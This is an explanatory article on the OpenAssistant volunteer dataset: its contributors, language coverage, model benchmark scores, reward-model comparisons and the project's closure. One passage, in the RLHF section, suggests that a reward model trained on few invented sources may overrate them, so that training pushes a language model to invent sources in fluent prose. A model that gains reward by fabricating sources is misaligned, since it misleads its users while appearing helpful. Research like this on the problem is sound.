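Kilcher and colleagues recruited 270 volunteers for a survey through Discord. Of these, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. For 111 of them, OpenAssistant was the first community project they had contributed to. They responded to six statements about the work:

| Statement | Agreed | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The website made clear what to do | 81% | 8% |
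| I could always ask the community and moderators for help | 59% | 10% |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62% | 10% |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41% | 21% |
| The messages I rated or ranked were of really high quality | 59% | 11% |
| Overall, I'm glad I contributed | 96% | 1% |

The respondents were about 2% of all volunteers and probably not typical. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledge that their method favoured people who were active on Discord, and volunteers who left after a few tasks were unlikely to be there when the survey came out. The 96% is therefore weak evidence about the many people who did only a few tasks. The age and gender figures could also be inaccurate, although Kilcher and colleagues apply the 89.1% to annotators in general when they discuss bias.

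The volunteers were mostly young men, so their questions and preferred answers may differ from those of the wider public. The English messages still cover many subjects, including cooking, music and quantum physics. Kilcher and colleagues gave one of their models political tests and found its answers more balanced and varied than ChatGPT's. They call this result very preliminary, and the tests didn't measure other kinds of bias.

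### Many languages, few finished conversations

OASST2 has messages in 41 languages and dialects, including Bavarian and Swabian, but OpenAssistant counts only 28 in the finished trees. English makes up 48% of the messages in those trees and Spanish 21%.

Much of the Spanish share of the data is probably due to Carlos Santana, a Spanish YouTuber who explains AI. Kilcher and colleagues thank him for promoting the website widely to Spanish speakers. They also compared when new contributors joined with when videos about the project appeared, and concluded that media events had influenced its growth.

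The table compares all the messages collected in some of the languages with those that ended up in finished trees:

| Language | Collected | In finished trees | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 85,115 | 64,513 | 76% |
| Spanish | 47,513 | 28,199 | 59% |
| Russian | 15,990 | 13,935 | 87% |
| Chinese | 11,205 | 8,615 | 77% |
| German | 8,398 | 6,145 | 73% |
| Japanese | 1,904 | 788 | 41% |
| Korean | 1,635 | 24 | 1% |
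| Dutch | 1,354 | 72 | 5% |
| Arabic | 1,274 | 80 | 6% |
| Swedish | 763 | 1 | under 1% |
| Galician | 574 | 0 | 0% |

Finished trees average almost ten messages, so the 24 Korean messages may come from two or three trees. The single Swedish message can't be a finished tree by itself and probably belongs to a conversation in another language.

The most likely explanation is that small languages had too few active volunteers, especially reviewers. The published counts don't confirm this, because they don't show at what stage the trees in each language got stuck. If only a handful of Korean speakers were active in a given week, a prompt could wait a long time for its three reviews. Prompts in the lottery had already passed review, but their trees still needed people to write replies. Wrong language tags may account for some of the gap.

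Publicity didn't solve this problem. Spanish had almost three times as many messages as Russian, but a much smaller share of them ended up in finished trees. Many newcomers may have joined at once, written a lot of prompts, and left before the trees were complete.

Aya, a volunteer project from the research arm of the AI company Cohere, covered more languages than OpenAssistant with fewer people. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports that about 3,000 contributors in 119 countries produced about 204,000 pairs of prompts and answers in 65 languages. Volunteers could write both a prompt and its answer, or correct an existing pair. One fluent speaker could produce a complete example, while OpenAssistant needed several people for each one. The drawback is that Aya's examples are single exchanges, without follow-up questions or rankings of alternative answers.

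### What the first models gained

Kilcher and colleagues trained several models with OpenAssistant data and compared them with base models, which had no such training. They published these scores:

| Model | Language tests | Chat rating | OpenAI Evals | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 12B, base | 60.33 | – | – | – |
| Pythia 12B, SFT | 60.28 | 997 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Falcon 40B, base | 72.29 | – | – | – |
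| Falcon 40B, SFT on top-ranked threads | 74.04 | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Falcon 40B, SFT on mixed data | 74.40 | 1053 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA 65B, base | 67.24 | – | – | – |
| LLaMA 30B, SFT | 68.03 | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 68.51 | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | – | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |

The language score averages seven tests of reading, common sense and science knowledge. The chat rating works like a chess rating, with language models judging the replies. OpenAI Evals is a varied set of tests. The programming score is the share of short coding problems a model solves.

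Kilcher and colleagues write that models trained on their data consistently outperform the baselines. Falcon gained about two points, but Pythia's score fell by 0.05 points, which is too little to matter but contradicts the claim. The trained LLaMA models beat a base model twice their size, but the table has no score for the 30B base model, so it doesn't show how much the training added.

Some of the gains may also come from other data, because OpenAssistant conversations made up only about a third of the roughly 88,000 examples in Falcon's mixed training set. The set also contained school mathematics and programming exercises.

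The Falcon model trained only on top-ranked threads is a better test of the volunteers' work. It had the highest chat rating in the table, above ChatGPT's, but it solved 9% of the programming problems, while ChatGPT solved 72%. Falcon apparently learned from the data to write replies that a language model rated highly, but it did not become a capable programmer. Users also told Kilcher and colleagues that OpenAssistant models seemed less robotic than commercial ones, but this evidence is anecdotal.

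An outside group, Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues (2023), found a similar pattern in *QLoRA*, which introduced a method for fine-tuning large models with much less memory. They used it to train a family of models called Guanaco on only about 9,000 OpenAssistant conversations, with the top-ranked reply at each step. The largest Guanaco model reached 99.3% of ChatGPT's score on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The OpenAssistant subset also produced better chatbots than a much larger collection of conventional language tasks, although the larger collection led to better results on a multiple-choice knowledge test.

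Both groups used the volunteers' rankings to select replies for SFT, which was simpler than training a reward model and gave more convincing results.

### Did ranking human replies weaken RLHF?

RLHF raised LLaMA's chat rating from 979 to 1068 and its language score by half a point. Its OpenAI Evals score hardly changed, and its programming score fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Kilcher and colleagues contrast these mixed results with the uniform and significant gains OpenAI reported for InstructGPT.

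They suspect that ranking mostly human replies is partly responsible. A person may answer too briefly or make spelling mistakes, while a model is more likely to invent a source in fluent prose. A reward model trained on few mistakes like invented sources may score them too highly, and RLHF then trains the language model to make them more often.

Kilcher and colleagues planned to test this by collecting rankings of their own models' replies. OpenAI's project differed from theirs in many ways, so the test would have had to keep other factors the same, such as the prompts and the number of rankings.

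Some indirect evidence comes from the chip maker NVIDIA. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained the same base model, Llama 3 70B, as a reward model on four datasets. They then tested it on RewardBench, a collection of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse reply. The scores are the percentages of pairs in which the better reply got the higher reward:

| Training data | Overall | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
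|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 79.1 | 91.3 | 59.2 | 76.0 | 89.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 73.9 | 94.4 | 54.6 | 81.2 | 65.6 |
| HelpSteer | 66.1 | 93.3 | 59.7 | 56.8 | 54.9 |

HH-RLHF is Anthropic's preference dataset, whose replies came from a model. Models also wrote 94% of the replies in HelpSteer2. OpenAssistant, whose ranked replies were written by people, beat HH-RLHF by five points, whereas a severe handicap from ranking human replies should have put it behind both datasets. The hypothesis could still be right about RLHF, because training pushes a language model toward replies that the reward model overrates, and a fixed set of test pairs contains few of those.

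OpenAssistant's weak safety score may instead be due to LAION's rule against requests that the assistant could only refuse, which left the reward model with few good refusals to learn from.

### Volunteers, paid workers and AI judges

NVIDIA's results also allow a rough comparison of volunteers with paid annotators. For HelpSteer, NVIDIA paid about 200 people, and one person rated each reply. The reward model trained on HelpSteer scored 13 points below the one trained on OpenAssistant's volunteer data. For HelpSteer2, NVIDIA paid about 1,000 people in the US through the data company Scale AI, and at least three people rated each reply. The reward model trained on HelpSteer2 scored almost ten points above the OpenAssistant one.

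Pay alone can't explain this order. Wang and colleagues report that the HelpSteer2 annotators' agreement on helpfulness was at first only 0.465, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. It rose to 0.706 after the researchers clarified the instructions, removed unreliable annotators and kept the three closest ratings for each reply, and to 0.791 after a final round of filtering. The researchers and their vendor threw out about half of all annotations. A project with unpaid reviewers can hardly discard half their work.

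HelpSteer consists of business tasks such as summarising documents, while HelpSteer2 draws on prompts from real ChatGPT users and has replies from stronger models. HelpSteer2 is also limited to English and leaves out programming, whereas OpenAssistant accepted code and dozens of languages.

It is less certain how far other people share the volunteers' preferences. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) showed 24 people pairs of English replies from OASST1 while tracking their eye movements. In 58% of trials, participants chose the reply the volunteers had ranked higher, compared with about 50% expected from guessing. The figure ranged from 42% to 70% across the eight groups of participants.

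This is a poor match, especially as Lopez-Cardona and colleagues had picked the replies furthest apart in each ranking. Noise in the volunteers' rankings could be one reason, and the experiment itself could be another. All the participants had at least a master's degree, the replies had to fit on a screen, and a person sitting at an eye tracker probably doesn't look up facts. The study has no expert judgement of which replies were correct, so it can't show whether the volunteers or the participants chose better.

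Language models now do much of this judging. *TaP* (2025), which presents an automated method for generating preference data, reports nearly 80% agreement among human annotators. Agreement between people and models was close to 80% or higher, and among models it was above 90%. Models evidently agree with each other more than people do, but they may also share the same mistakes. For example, several models might choose the same answer because they all prefer long ones, even when it isn't the better answer.

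Companies still pay for human rankings. Reward models trained on *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later human-annotated dataset, beat those trained on three other recent datasets by more than five percentage points. OpenAssistant was no longer among the datasets compared. Wang and colleagues had already written in 2024 that OpenAssistant and other early open datasets had become less relevant for training the best-aligned models.

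### New uses for the conversations

NVIDIA also used the trees in a way that didn't depend on the volunteers' rankings. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues had real users' messages but had removed ChatGPT's answers for legal reasons, so they needed a model that could write replacements that fit what the user said next.

They trained a reward model for this on OpenAssistant's trees. For two replies to the same message, it learned to give a higher score to the one from which the conversation continued. Another model, trained partly on OpenAssistant's prompter messages, estimated how likely the user's next message was after each candidate answer. The follow-up questions, for which the project had set no strict quality requirements, helped build a newer dataset.

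Researchers have also studied whether the prompts resemble those of real users. *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets* compares seven English collections and finds that OASST1's vocabulary is most similar to that of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users chose to share. The prompts in these two collections are equally varied in meaning, and more varied than those in medical or business collections.

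The survey says the vocabulary is similar because both sets contain conversations between people and language models. This is wrong for OASST1, in which volunteers wrote both roles, so the similarity suggests that they were fairly good at imagining what a chatbot user might ask. Some may also have drawn on their own use of ChatGPT. One common phrase in OASST1 is "you to act as", which is typical of instructions that give a chatbot a role.

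OpenAssistant's data is unsuitable for some research because people wrote the replies. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *The ShareLM Collection and Plugin*, left it out of their collection of more than 2.3 million conversations because they wanted people's exchanges with actual models. They also argue that one-time datasets alone can't meet researchers' needs, since models and users' preferences change. Their browser plugin keeps collecting conversations that people have anyway, which takes far less effort than writing both sides of a chat.

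### Why the project closed

A discussion in the code repository shows that there were reasons for the closure besides the burden of infrastructure and moderation. In *The Biggest Problem with Open Assistant Right Now*, JuliaBonita accused the organisers of poor communication and recalled that the website's homepage had included talk of creating a "revolution". A reply on behalf of the founding team said that all the founders had other obligations, such as jobs and companies, and that too few qualified volunteers wanted to contribute or take over managing the project. It invited anyone interested in reviving the project to get in touch.

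Small tasks suited volunteers who came and went. But a few people had to commit for months to keep servers online and supervise moderators, and leaderboard points did little to encourage that commitment.

According to Willison, the organisers nevertheless declared the project a success because other teams had used the dataset to train their models. Guanaco and NVIDIA's work are evidence of that use. The founders' larger aim, an open assistant that people could run on their own computers, was harder to achieve. One participant in the repository discussion complained that even 11 GB of graphics card memory was too little for the models.

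For people without such hardware, Hugging Face offered an OpenAssistant model on its free chat site, HuggingChat. Hugging Face's closing notice, *HuggingChat is closing for now*, lists OpenAssistant first among the models the site served in its 27 months. The dataset, model weights and training code are still online, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Open Assistant* entry from December 2025, though some pages documenting the training hardware have disappeared.
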